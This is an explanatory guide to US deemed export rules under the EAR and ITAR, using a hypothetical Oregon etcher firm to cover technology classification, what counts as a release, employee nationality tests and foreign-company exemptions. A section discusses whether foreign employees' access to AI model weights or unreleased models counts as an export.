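# Deemed Export Rules: Sharing Controlled Technology with Foreign Employees, and What They Mean for Access to Unreleased AI Models

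## What the deemed export rule is and why it exists

In United States law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The government treats the release as an export to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. Suppose a chip maker in California hires a Chinese citizen as an engineer on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers. A colleague then shows the engineer the process recipe for a controlled chip, which lists the temperatures, gas flows, timings and order of the steps. If the company would have needed a license to email that recipe to Shanghai, it needed one before the colleague showed it to the engineer. Without the license, the company has illegally exported the recipe to China.

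The comparison with the email is close to the official test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the rule, a firm must apply for a license if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. The need for a license can therefore depend on the engineer's nationality and immigration status. The company may not need one to show the recipe to a British colleague, and the rule does not apply to a Chinese citizen who has a green card. The need for a license can also depend on how the technology is shared, because the rule covers a "release", which BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or a spoken or written exchange of it.

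The law firm Buchalter warns employers who sponsor visa holders that routine workplace access can trigger a license requirement even when no information leaves the country (*Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, 2026).

### Two sets of regulations

Two sets of regulations contain a rule of this kind. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. Each has its own statute, agency and list of controlled items, as the law review note *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains.

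| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology | Defense articles and technical data |
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 |
| Department | Commerce | State |
| Office | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) |
| List | Commerce Control List | United States Munitions List |

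The California recipe would normally fall under the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act is the statute behind the EAR, and it contains the deemed export rule itself. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines "export" as either shipping an item out of the country or giving a foreign person in the United States source code or technology related to the item. "Technology" includes information, written down or not, needed to develop, produce or use an item.

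A company can give the engineer a finished chip, inside a laptop, without making a deemed export, but explaining how to make the chip can be one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) draws a similar distinction for software, covering source code, the text that programmers write and read, but explicitly excluding object code, the version a machine runs.

Congress included a statement of policy in the 2018 act that supports arguments for both a stricter and a looser deemed export rule. Congress called for controls that preserve American military superiority and keep dangerous items out of the wrong hands. It also directed the government to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary, and to keep evaluating how they affect American leadership in science and engineering.

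### The control list and the license

A firm checks the Commerce Control List to find out whether its technology is controlled. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the firm can use to look up the reasons for control. The first digit gives the broad field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers), and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment and components, B for the machinery that makes or tests them, D for software, and E for technology.

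The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* includes an example for applicants that shows how the export control codes fit together. A foreign employee will help develop and produce a component listed under 3A001, and will be in charge of a manufacturing line whose machines are listed under 3B002, 3B003 and 3B004. The technology for developing and using all of these is listed under 3E001. That is the entry that matters for a deemed export, because it covers the knowledge rather than the components and machines the employee handles.

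Most ordinary technology has no entry of its own on the list and falls into a residual class known as EAR99, which usually needs no license. Published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results researchers ordinarily publish, fall outside the EAR altogether. However, Cremean points out that unlisted items of US origin are still subject to controls based on who will use them and for what.

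A license is the government's written permission for a particular release. For employment, it authorizes a named firm to share specified technology with a specified foreign person for a described job, and it nearly always comes with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's standard conditions limit the transfer to the minimum the person needs for the job, cap the license at two years, and require the firm to tell the employee about them in writing. The employee must then certify in writing that he or she understands the conditions and will not pass the technology on without authorization.

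The conditions for chip technology are much more specific. One bars the release of technical data more advanced than the 65-nanometer generation of chips. Another bars the employee from the design of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Sample conditions from 2007 also ruled out access to "neural network technology", the family of methods behind current AI models. Even with an approved license, an engineer may therefore have much less than full access to the laboratory.

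### Where the rule came from

The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, added the rule to the EAR on March 22, 1994, through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994). The new text treated "any release of technology or source code to a foreign national" as an export to that person's home country or countries. From the start, the rule exempted permanent residents and protected individuals, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum.

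In its notice, the bureau described the 1994 amendment as codifying a "long standing interpretation" and bringing the EAR into line with the ITAR, but it didn't say when that interpretation began. *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's review of the rule for the Secretary of Commerce, traces the regime to the Export Administration Act of 1979. The practice is therefore older than the 1994 regulatory text, though how much older is unknown.

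The bureau also used its claim of continuity to justify issuing the rule without a proposal or comment period, and the rule took effect the same day. It said the regulation involved a foreign and military affairs function, which exempts it from the usual procedure, and "does not impose a new control". Industry and universities got a chance to comment about a decade later, when BIS asked for views on tightening the rule. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee recounts that BIS received 311 public comments, many warning that the changes would cover routine work by foreign students and employees, and withdrew the plan in May 2006.

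The 1979 act lapsed in August 2001 when Congress failed to agree on an extension, and the executive branch kept the EAR in force under presidential emergency powers, a shakier legal basis. The 2018 act gave the regulations a permanent statute. It also included the release of technology to foreign persons in the definition of an export, so it is now hard to argue that Commerce invented the idea. What counts as a release is still open to dispute.

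### The official rationale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule in its answer to applicants who ask why it wants so much personal data about an employee. Referring to design know-how, it writes that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. This is plausible, because written instructions for a difficult job leave out the adjustments and failed attempts that a colleague at the next bench can explain. It would be odd for the government to control documents but ignore what colleagues share in person.

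The rule also exists because a person who gains knowledge in the United States may carry it abroad at any time, as the Deemed Export Advisory Committee explained. Border controls do little about this, since customs officers cannot inspect what a traveler knows. The government therefore applies its check when the knowledge is shared, the last point at which a firm can still withhold it.

The arguments that foreign employees might take controlled know-how home, and that requiring a license reduces this risk, both rest on common sense. BIS cites no study of how often employees do this or how much the requirement reduces it. The rule also applies whenever such a transfer is possible, based on the technology and the person's nationality. Officials consider the person's own record only when they review the license application.

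In 2007 the Deemed Export Advisory Committee found that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control regimes that licensed deemed exports. US allies relied largely on visa screening, intelligence and the protection of commercial secrets, or did not regulate "intangible exports" at all. No treaty requires the rule, so the US government can change or drop it on its own.

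### A rule about access, and its effect on hiring

The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the EAR neither prohibits nor regulates the hiring of foreign nationals, and that it does not cover employment matters. The regulations govern what foreign employees may see and learn after they arrive. A chip maker with foreign staff in both research and accounting would probably need licenses for the researchers who work with controlled technology, but not for the accountants. It might also need one for a foreign training manager outside the research division if the job involves teaching the controlled process.

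In practice, the firm has to keep the employee away from the controlled work while an application is pending, and if the job consists of that work, the employee may have little left to do. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee gave a hypothetical example. A foreign national from a country of concern earns a doctorate at an American university, and a US company chooses them as the best candidate to lead research on a new commercial material. The company needs a license because the Defense Department is interested in the material.

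If the license conditions block access to key information, hiring the best candidate may no longer make sense, and both the company and the military lose. The company could hire the person anyway and work around the conditions, but the project would suffer. With full access, the project may well succeed, but the researcher may later go home and tell a foreign manufacturer everything. The committee saw risk in each of these options. The simplest alternative is to hire a citizen or green card holder, but qualified engineers are in short supply. Employers can choose this alternative even though the EAR doesn't mention hiring.

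### Model weights and unreleased models

An AI company's equivalent of the process recipe is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how to combine them, the weights make up the entire working system, and anyone with a copy can run it. An engineer who can open the weights file therefore has something at least as valuable as the chip maker's recipe. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

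Most employees never access the weights. They type questions into a model that the developer uses or tests internally but has not released, and read the answers. This looks more like using a product than receiving the technology behind it, but some of the information in the answers might itself be controlled. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. A foreign employee who tests such a model on chemical or biological weapons could receive controlled technology in the reply, even if the model itself is not on any control list.

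The question affects a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were born or educated abroad, though some will since have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when Commerce barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the AI developer's models for about two weeks. Commerce warned that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

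### The steps a firm takes

A firm with controlled technology and foreign staff works through the rule in roughly this order:

1. Classify the technology. The firm decides whether the EAR or the ITAR applies, finds the ECCN if there is one, and asks whether the access it has in mind would amount to a release.
2. Establish the employee's status: whether he or she is a foreign person and, if so, which country the law will treat as the destination.
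3. Put the two answers together. If that technology needs a license for that country and no exception applies, the firm sends BIS an application with a résumé and a letter explaining the job and the technology.
4. Write and run a technology control plan, the firm's procedures for who may reach controlled technology, how it limits access and how it checks. BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.
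5. Look for violations, and decide whether to disclose them to the government.

The steps overlap. BIS asks applicants to describe their control plan in the application, so a firm has to start the fourth step before it can finish the third. The firm may also have to repeat the second step, because the standard license conditions require it to record when an employee changes visa or gets a green card, and a green card ends the need for a license.

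## Deciding whether information is controlled and whether access to it is a release

Before a firm looks at an employee's nationality, it has to work out what kind of information it holds and whether the planned access would reveal it. If the information falls outside the EAR, or the employee never sees it, there is no deemed export and the firm can skip the later steps.

Suppose a firm in Oregon makes plasma etchers, the machines that carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers. Its newest etcher falls under 3B001, an entry for chip-making equipment, and several of the firm's engineers are foreign persons. The firm wants to know whether it can give them a published paper about the machine, a user manual, a process recipe and a tour of the factory.

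### What counts as technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the current text of part 734 of the EAR, subjects nearly every item in the United States to the regulations unless an exclusion applies. Information is subject to them only if it is technology. The Bureau counts as technology any information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or for a narrower activity such as installing or repairing it. Technology can be a drawing, a formula, a spoken remark or something a person learns by looking. The Oregon firm's payroll and sales forecasts don't tell anyone how to build or run an etcher, so they are outside the EAR even if they are confidential.

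| Term | What it covers | Example at the etcher firm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | All stages before serial production, including design research, analysis, prototypes and pilot production | Simulations of gas flow in a new chamber |
| Production | Product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance | The procedure for coating the chamber walls |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing | A complete set of service manuals |

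The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts information as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities in the last row, because the definition joins them with "and". An operator's guide that covers only running and cleaning the machine doesn't qualify. BIS applies this test to the technology "available to the foreign national", so splitting the service manuals into six files and giving them all to the same engineer probably wouldn't keep them from counting as "use" technology. Some control list entries name single activities, and information about any one of those is enough, so the firm has to read the entry as well as the definitions.

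Production technology for a listed machine is not always controlled. The list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, under the rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. "Required" covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an imaginary product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or above. Production methods A, B and C can get the product to 399 MHz, and a manufacturer who adds methods D and E can reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

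The etcher firm can reason the same way. Much of what its engineers know, such as how to seal a vacuum chamber, probably applies equally to older machines under looser controls. The new machine may fall under 3B001 only because of a few parts of its design, and an engineer is needed to identify them.

Required technology stays controlled when a firm applies it to a less capable product, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Deemed Export" FAQs*. If the manufacturer in the example used D and E to make a cheap 300 MHz version more reliable, D and E would still be controlled. Some entries have no performance threshold. For a military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is that it is for military use, so any technology peculiar to making it military counts as required, however minor.

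BIS once proposed a much longer definition of "peculiarly responsible." Twelve commenters said the draft was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. BIS agreed and left it out of *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that produced most of the definitions in this section. The test still depends on engineering judgment, and two careful firms could apply it differently.

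### Finding the ECCN

A firm finds the ECCN for its technology by starting with the item the technology is about:

1. Check whether another agency has exclusive control, above all the State Department under the ITAR.
2. Find the entry for the item. For the new etcher this is 3B001.
3. Find the technology entry that refers to that item. Technology for 3B001 machines normally belongs under 3E001, while technology for the lesser equipment in 3B991 and 3B992 belongs under 3E991.
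4. Read which activities the technology entry names, and separate the information that is "required" from the rest.
5. If no entry describes the information, treat it as EAR99.

The same document can contain technology with different ECCNs. In the preamble to the 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for a military one. The technology common to both switches keeps its civil classification, 9E991. Only the technology added for the military version falls under 9E610, which has much stricter controls. A firm that redesigns a product therefore has to reclassify only the technology that changed.

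Even EAR99 technology can require a license, depending on who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a firm that plans to discuss proprietary technology in an executive training program. The technology doesn't need a license for India, but one participant is on sabbatical from an Indian organization on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to extra license requirements. The firm needs a license for that participant because sharing technology with an employee counts as sharing it with the employer. It would not need one if it taught only from published material.

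A firm that cannot decide may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification or an advisory opinion. BIS warns, however, that nobody may rely on its answer as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. If the doubt is about whether the ITAR applies, the firm has to ask the State Department.

### Technical data under the ITAR

The ITAR's counterpart to technology is technical data. Data that the Munitions List doesn't specifically name falls under the ITAR only if it is "directly related" to a defense article, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016. Suppose a company makes an EAR-controlled component for a fighter aircraft on the Munitions List. The know-how for making the component stays under the EAR, even though the aircraft couldn't fly without it. Likewise, data for making an ITAR component stays under the ITAR even if the factory makes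 the component with ordinary commercial machines.

In 2016 the two agencies relied on the dictionary meaning of "directly related" while the State Department worked on a definition. They told firms to ask DDTC about any remaining doubts.

The ITAR also control some help between colleagues that the EAR generally do not. As reproduced on CustomsMobile, the ITAR define a "defense service" to include assisting or training a foreign person in the design, manufacture, repair or use of a defense article, "whether in the United States or abroad". The EAR regulate technology, software and goods, and control services only in a few cases, such as support for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. An engineer who coaches a foreign colleague using only published material has released no EAR technology, but if the subject is a missile, the coaching may still be a defense service,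 and the firm should check the ITAR first.

### Source code and object code

The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. BIS has not explained why at length, but the distinction makes sense because a programmer can read source code and learn the method behind it. Object code ordinarily runs without showing the user how it works, so giving someone a copy is closer to giving them a finished chip. The etcher firm can let a foreign engineer run the machine's control software, but may need a license to give that engineer access to the folder containing its source code. AI model weights fit neither description well, since people don't write them and can't read them as instructions.

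The exclusion for object code applies only to sharing inside the United States. If the firm emails the compiled program to Shanghai, that is an ordinary export. The exclusion also doesn't cover what the program displays. If the control software shows the engineer a controlled recipe, the engineer has received controlled technology, even if the program itself is excluded.

Encryption software has a looser rule within the United States. Under § 734.17, sharing encryption source code there is an export only if the code goes to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. Technology about encryption is still subject to the deemed export rule.

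### Published information and patents

Technology counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Access can require payment, so technology described in a journal qualifies if anyone can buy a subscription. Technology presented at an open conference, held in a public library or posted on a public website also qualifies. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction.

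The exclusion starts before publication. Under § 734.7, an author may send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organizers if the author intends it to become public once accepted. The same rule applies to material sent to researchers doing fundamental research.

A firm can usually take its own unclassified technology out of the EAR by posting it online. One commenter on the 2016 rule called this a "loophole", and another warned of deliberate abuse, but the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the reading. It also agreed that the rule's definition of "published" doesn't address material posted without the owner's permission, and left such cases to other laws. In practice, firms' desire to protect trade secrets limits use of the loophole, because publishing technology also gives it to competitors.

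Some encryption software stays subject to the EAR even after it is published, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool could use directly to make the frame or receiver of certain firearms.

Like published information, technology in a patent, or in an application that a patent office has opened to the public, is not subject to the EAR. Know-how that the inventor left out of the patent can still be controlled, and a patent on a chip process rarely includes every setting an engineer would need. Unpublished applications also remain subject to control, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. When a foreign national works with technology he or she invented, there is no deemed export because nobody has transferred anything.

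Two smaller exclusions also matter to a technology firm. The EAR do not cover non-proprietary descriptions of a system or what a university teaches in a catalog course. Five commenters wanted the exclusion for system descriptions to include some proprietary ones. BIS refused and said that whether the owner would readily share the information with competitors is "a fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR apply.

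### When a company laboratory loses the research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion covers research in science, engineering and mathematics. It applies only if the researchers intend to publish the results and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Before 2016 the rules were organized by type of institution. They now apply the same criteria to every institution, so a company laboratory can qualify on the same terms as a university.

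Research can also stop qualifying as fundamental research, sometimes partway through a project. Suppose the etcher firm's researchers study how plasma behaves near a wafer's edge and plan to publish everything. A foreign colleague can work on the project without a license. Six months in, the researchers find an effect that sharply improves the machine, and management decides to keep it secret. Under a note to § 734.8, the result becomes subject to the EAR once the firm makes that decision. If the result is also "required" technology under 3E001, the firm may need a license before it shares anything further with the colleague. The note's wording suggests that the change applies from then on and does not make the earlier conversations illegal.

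Research can be reviewed before publication and still qualify for the exclusion. The firm may check a paper to protect patent rights, as long as this delays publication only temporarily. An outside sponsor may check that the paper doesn't accidentally disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied. But if the contract lets the sponsor decide which findings become public, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the research as proprietary.

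Many companies require a manager to approve every paper, and § 734.8 doesn't address this directly. It requires that researchers be "free to publish" without restriction. If a manager can block a paper for commercial reasons, the researchers probably aren't. A company that wants to rely on the exclusion would be safer deciding at the start which projects it will publish and giving up its veto over them.

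The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything that goes into it. If the firm gives its researchers a controlled recipe to start from, that recipe is still controlled, even if they will publish every result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a similar example, in which a company shares proprietary technology with a university under a non-disclosure agreement. The university may need a license before it shows that technology to a foreign researcher. Six commenters argued that a draft of the limit on inputs arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. BIS simplified the wording but kept the limit. The exclusion never covers physical products of research, such as prototypes.

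The loss need not be permanent. If the restrictions on publication expire or the firm lifts them, the results qualify again.

### When access becomes a release

Controlled technology can be stored on a server without a deemed export taking place, because an inspection is a release only if it "reveals" the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because by definition it reveals nothing. If a foreign engineer's account can open the recipe folder, the release happens only when the engineer opens the file and reads it.

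The older guidance was stricter. The *"Deemed Export" FAQs* described technology as released when it was "available" to foreign nationals for visual inspection. A BIS page for license applicants still uses another old definition, which counts inspecting American equipment and facilities as a release. BIS removed that wording from the regulation because looking at a machine does not necessarily teach the viewer anything about making it. A firm that relies on the older pages will treat too many things as exports.

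"Reveals" is still a vague word. BIS first proposed the word "gleaned" for information obtained through inspection, but a commenter objected that how much people glean depends on their expertise, which a firm cannot measure. BIS switched to "revealed", which helps a little, but a glimpse into an open etching chamber may still reveal nothing to an accountant and a good deal to someone who designs such chambers. The regulation sets no minimum time or level of detail, and inspection can include listening or touching as well as looking.

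The other form of release, a spoken or written exchange, is usually easier to recognize. It includes answering a question in a corridor.

### Passwords and encrypted storage

Passwords, decryption keys and network access codes are "access information" if they let someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. The EAR have separate rules for the person who hands over access information and the person who uses it. Access information is not itself technology, so the firm does not classify it.

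If a manager gives a foreign engineer the password to an encrypted recipe database, knowing that the engineer will read recipes that need a license, § 734.19 requires the same authorization as handing over the recipes. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, and the government can infer it if the manager willfully avoids finding out what is in the database.

The engineer who logs in also causes a release under § 734.15(b), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can hold a person liable even if they didn't know the file contained controlled technology. BIS wrote this provision largely to make clear that a hacker who breaks into a database is responsible for the release and the victim normally is not. But as written, it also covers an employee who opens the wrong folder by mistake.

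Encryption matters most when data leaves the country. If the etcher firm keeps a backup of its recipes in Ireland, sending them there would ordinarily be an export. Under § 734.18 it is not an export if the data meets all of these conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a federal standard known as FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
- The firm does not intentionally store it in a country in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.

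The end-to-end encryption requirement excludes many ordinary cloud services. The data must stay encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it, so a firm cannot use the carve-out if its cloud provider holds the keys. A security boundary is a company's own protected network, and it cannot extend across a national border. Inside it, the company may decrypt files to scan them for viruses. Data that only passes through an embargoed country on the internet doesn't count as stored there.

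For staff inside the United States, encryption changes less. A foreign system administrator who handles encrypted files without a key has received nothing, and the same is true of one who could open unencrypted files but never does. The practical advantage of encryption is that the firm can show the administrator could not have read the files, rather than having to show that he or she did not.

### The paper, the manual, the recipe and the tour

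The etcher firm can now answer its questions.

The paper appeared in a journal anyone can subscribe to, so the firm can give it to any of its engineers. But if a foreign colleague asks its authors which chamber pressures they used, and the paper doesn't list those pressures, the answer is unpublished technology and may be controlled.

Customers receive the user manual in confidence, so it isn't published. It explains how to install, run and maintain the etcher, which makes it technology. But it doesn't cover repair, overhaul or refurbishing, so it isn't "use" technology. If it also contains no development or production technology, and no entry lists the activities it does cover, the manual is EAR99 and usually needs no license. The firm should check the appendices before relying on this, because a drawing of the gas injector, included to help with troubleshooting, could be production technology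 for a 3B001 machine. Moving the drawing to a separate file would let the firm share the rest.

The recipe gives the machine settings for etching one layer of a customer's chip. This information covers the etcher's operation, which is only one of the six parts of "use", but it is also production technology for the chip. The firm therefore has to find out how the chip is classified, as well as its own machine. If the chip falls under 3A001, the parts of the recipe "peculiarly responsible" for its controlled performance belong under 3E001, but settings that any chip maker would use on an older, uncontrolled chip do not. Since both kinds of settings are probably in one file, the firm will likely treat the whole file as controlled and check each engineer's status before anyone opens it.

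For the tour, the firm has to ask what visitors will see and hear, since a tour is not itself an item to classify. Walking past closed machines probably reveals nothing that matters, but an open chamber on the assembly floor, a monitor showing a recipe or a drawing pinned to a wall might. The guide is a bigger risk than anything visitors see, because an engineer who explains how the firm solved a problem with the wafer's edge may be releasing what the firm has kept secret. The firm can plan the route, close the chambers, turn off the monitors and tell the guide which questions to decline.

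### Common errors

A firm that labels everything 3E001 has usually confused confidential information with controlled information. BIS's rule of thumb about competitors helps a firm tell whether the EAR apply, but not whether the technology is on the control list, and many valuable trade secrets are EAR99. A firm that over-classifies applies for licenses it doesn't need and keeps foreign engineers away from work they could lawfully do. Its staff may also stop taking the label seriously, which puts the few files that deserve it at greater risk.

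The opposite mistake is to protect the file but forget the other ways people share its contents. Suppose the etcher firm has set the permissions on its recipe folder correctly, but an engineer on a video call shares a whole screen to show a schedule while the recipe is open beside it. A foreign colleague who reads the recipe has received it through visual inspection, just as if someone had handed over a printout. If that colleague joined from a hotel in Shanghai, the firm has also made an ordinary export. The same can happen when someone pastes a few settings into a group chat, photographs a whiteboard or posts a recording of the meeting.

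## Establishing an employee's status and nationality within the law

Once a firm has classified its technology, it has to establish the status and nationality of each employee who would work with that technology. The firm may export illegally if it asks too few questions, but asking too many, or asking the wrong people, may break the law against discrimination in hiring.

### Who is a foreign person

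The ITAR's definition (eCFR, *§ 120.63 Foreign person*) treats a person as foreign unless he or she is a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, the part of the Immigration and Nationality Act that bans discrimination by employers. Protected individuals include US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum (asylees) and most permanent residents. The EAR makes the same distinction. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the EAR's term "foreign national" with the ITAR's "foreign person", without changing who was covered.

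According to the Justice Department, asylees and refugees who work at US companies can use controlled information under both sets of regulations without further approval, just as citizens can. The ITAR's clumsy wording could suggest otherwise. It describes a foreign person as someone who is not a permanent resident "or" not a protected individual, which, read literally, could include an asylee without a green card.

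Nearly everyone else counts as foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists tourists, students, sailors, airline staff, salespeople and diplomats, and it sets no minimum stay. A tourist who joins the etcher firm's factory tour for an hour is a foreign person. An engineer who has worked in Oregon on an H-1B for nine years is also a foreign person, because permission to work is not permanent residence. If the engineer applies for a green card, he or she stays foreign until the government grants it. An asylum applicant likewise stays foreign until the government grants asylum.

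The definition also covers foreign companies, governments and international organizations. If a US citizen visits the etcher firm on behalf of a Korean chip maker, the firm should ask whether it is sharing its technology with the visitor or with the visitor's employer.

The law draws this line by immigration status, without considering an individual's loyalties. A green-card holder from Shanghai could carry a process recipe home as easily as a colleague on an H-1B. The best argument for the distinction is that permanent residents, refugees and asylees can stay in the United States indefinitely, so they have less reason to leave. The Justice Department adds that the government thoroughly vets refugees and asylees before granting them status. Neither point guarantees anything about a particular person, but a green card, unlike loyalty, is something an employer can check in a minute.

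### Which country counts as the destination

For a foreign person, the firm next has to work out the destination country, and here the EAR and the ITAR differ.

Section 734.13 of the EAR treats a release as an export to only one country, the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Deemed exports*, explains that the status obtained last normally governs. An Indian citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada in 2019 therefore counts as Canadian. The test can also work against an employee, since a German citizen who later gains permanent residence in China counts as Chinese, even with a valid German passport.

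If a person's status is uncertain, the firm should ask BIS to decide which country the person has stronger ties to. BIS then considers family, professional, financial and employment ties. BIS's example of uncertainty is information that may link the person to prohibited activities such as missile or nuclear work. The regulation itself doesn't mention ties, so a firm would be unwise to weigh them on its own and pick the more convenient country.

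Defining "permanent residency" outside the United States is a harder problem. Countries issue many kinds of long-term permit, and some are permanent only as long as the holder keeps a job or an investment. Four commenters raised deemed export problems of this kind in 2016, and two wanted BIS to set criteria or switch to "legal residency". BIS agreed that the comments had merit but found the issues too complex to settle in that rule and left the term undefined.

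The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the ITAR rule published the same day, gives more help. To judge whether someone is a permanent resident of a foreign country, the department generally considers whether the person may live there indefinitely, work there, come and go without a visa, and vote or hold office. The department offered these factors for employees abroad, but a firm could reasonably use them as a guide for its own staff. It shouldn't treat them as a checklist, since many countries don't let permanent residents vote in national elections.

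The ITAR test is much broader. As CustomsMobile reproduces it, a release of technical data counts as an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". The test therefore covers any past or present citizenship, even one given up thirty years ago, but only current permanent residency.

A commenter asked the State Department to adopt the EAR's test so that firms could use one rule for both sets of regulations. The State Department refused, saying that export control reform was meant to put "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items" under the ITAR, and that counting every citizenship was part of that stricter control. It refused to exempt object code for the same reason, so a firm that is allowed to let a foreign engineer run EAR-controlled software might not be allowed to let the same engineer run software on the Munitions List.

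By counting former citizenships, the State Department's rule can disadvantage people for something they cannot undo and that may have little to do with their present lives. Someone who left Iran at the age of four and grew up in Toronto is in the same position as someone who left last year. However, a foreign government can put pressure on a former citizen who still has relatives there, even if that person now holds another passport.

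Both texts refer to citizenship and permanent residency but not to place of birth, although people have disputed whether officials should use country of birth anyway. A child born in Tehran to Canadian diplomats may never have been an Iranian citizen. The firm should therefore ask about citizenship rather than infer it from the birthplace in a passport.

### Four employees at the etcher firm

Suppose the Oregon etcher firm takes on a Pentagon contract to adapt its machine for a military chip. It now holds ITAR technical data as well as its 3E001 technology, and four of its engineers want to work on both.

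| Employee | Foreign person? | EAR: 3E001 technology | ITAR: technical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born green-card holder | No | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Iranian-born Canadian citizen on a work visa | Yes | Export to Canada, which usually needs no license | Export to both Canada and Iran if the engineer was ever an Iranian citizen; the State Department would normally refuse |
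| Chinese citizen on an H-1B | Yes | Export to China, which needs a license | Export to China, which the State Department has a policy of refusing |
| Asylee | No | No deemed export | No deemed export |

The result for the Canadian engineer assumes that Canadian citizenship is the engineer's most recent status. A personnel database with a single field for nationality cannot support both regimes. If the field lists Canada, the firm may make an illegal export to Iran when the engineer first opens a drawing for the military project. If it lists Iran, the firm will exclude the engineer from civilian work that the EAR probably allows.

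The Chinese citizen might get a license for the civilian work. There is little point in applying for one for the military project because, according to Just Security, the ITAR has a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals.

The firm has no decision to make about the asylee or the green-card holder, so it doesn't need to know which country the asylee fled or whether the green-card holder still has a Chinese passport. Firms have got into trouble for asking.

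### Employees of foreign companies

The etcher firm's technology can also reach foreign nationals through its customers. Suppose a Dutch chip maker receives controlled production technology from the firm and shows it to an Indian engineer at its plant in Eindhoven. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, this is a deemed reexport to India because the technology is released outside the United States to a citizen of a third country. Showing it to a Dutch colleague at the same plant would not be a deemed reexport. The rule again uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR version, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, counts every citizenship the person has held.

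The Dutch company has to get any license the release needs, as if it were sending the technology to India. A European employer therefore has to sort its staff by nationality to satisfy American law, even though its domestic law may forbid such sorting. Both agencies have responded with exemptions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* covers when a foreign company can share technology with foreign nationals without making a deemed reexport under the EAR. The company must be authorized to receive the technology. It can then share the technology with a national of any country to which the United States would allow the export without a license or under a license exception. It can also share it with regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners, if the release takes place in one of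 those countries or in the United States.

For other employees, the company needs both effective procedures to prevent diversion and a further safeguard. The safeguard can be a security clearance from the host government, or the company can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo and have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. Special arrangements also cover British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch companies.

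The ITAR has had a similar exemption since 2011, the eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. Its simplest route covers regular employees who are nationals exclusively of NATO or European Union countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They generally must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not receive hardware permanently. If domestic law rules out that route, the employer can rely on a host-government clearance or screening for substantive contacts.

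Both sets of regulations define substantive contacts in nearly the same words. They include:

- regular travel to a listed country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers and nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payments from it
- other acts that indicate a risk of diversion

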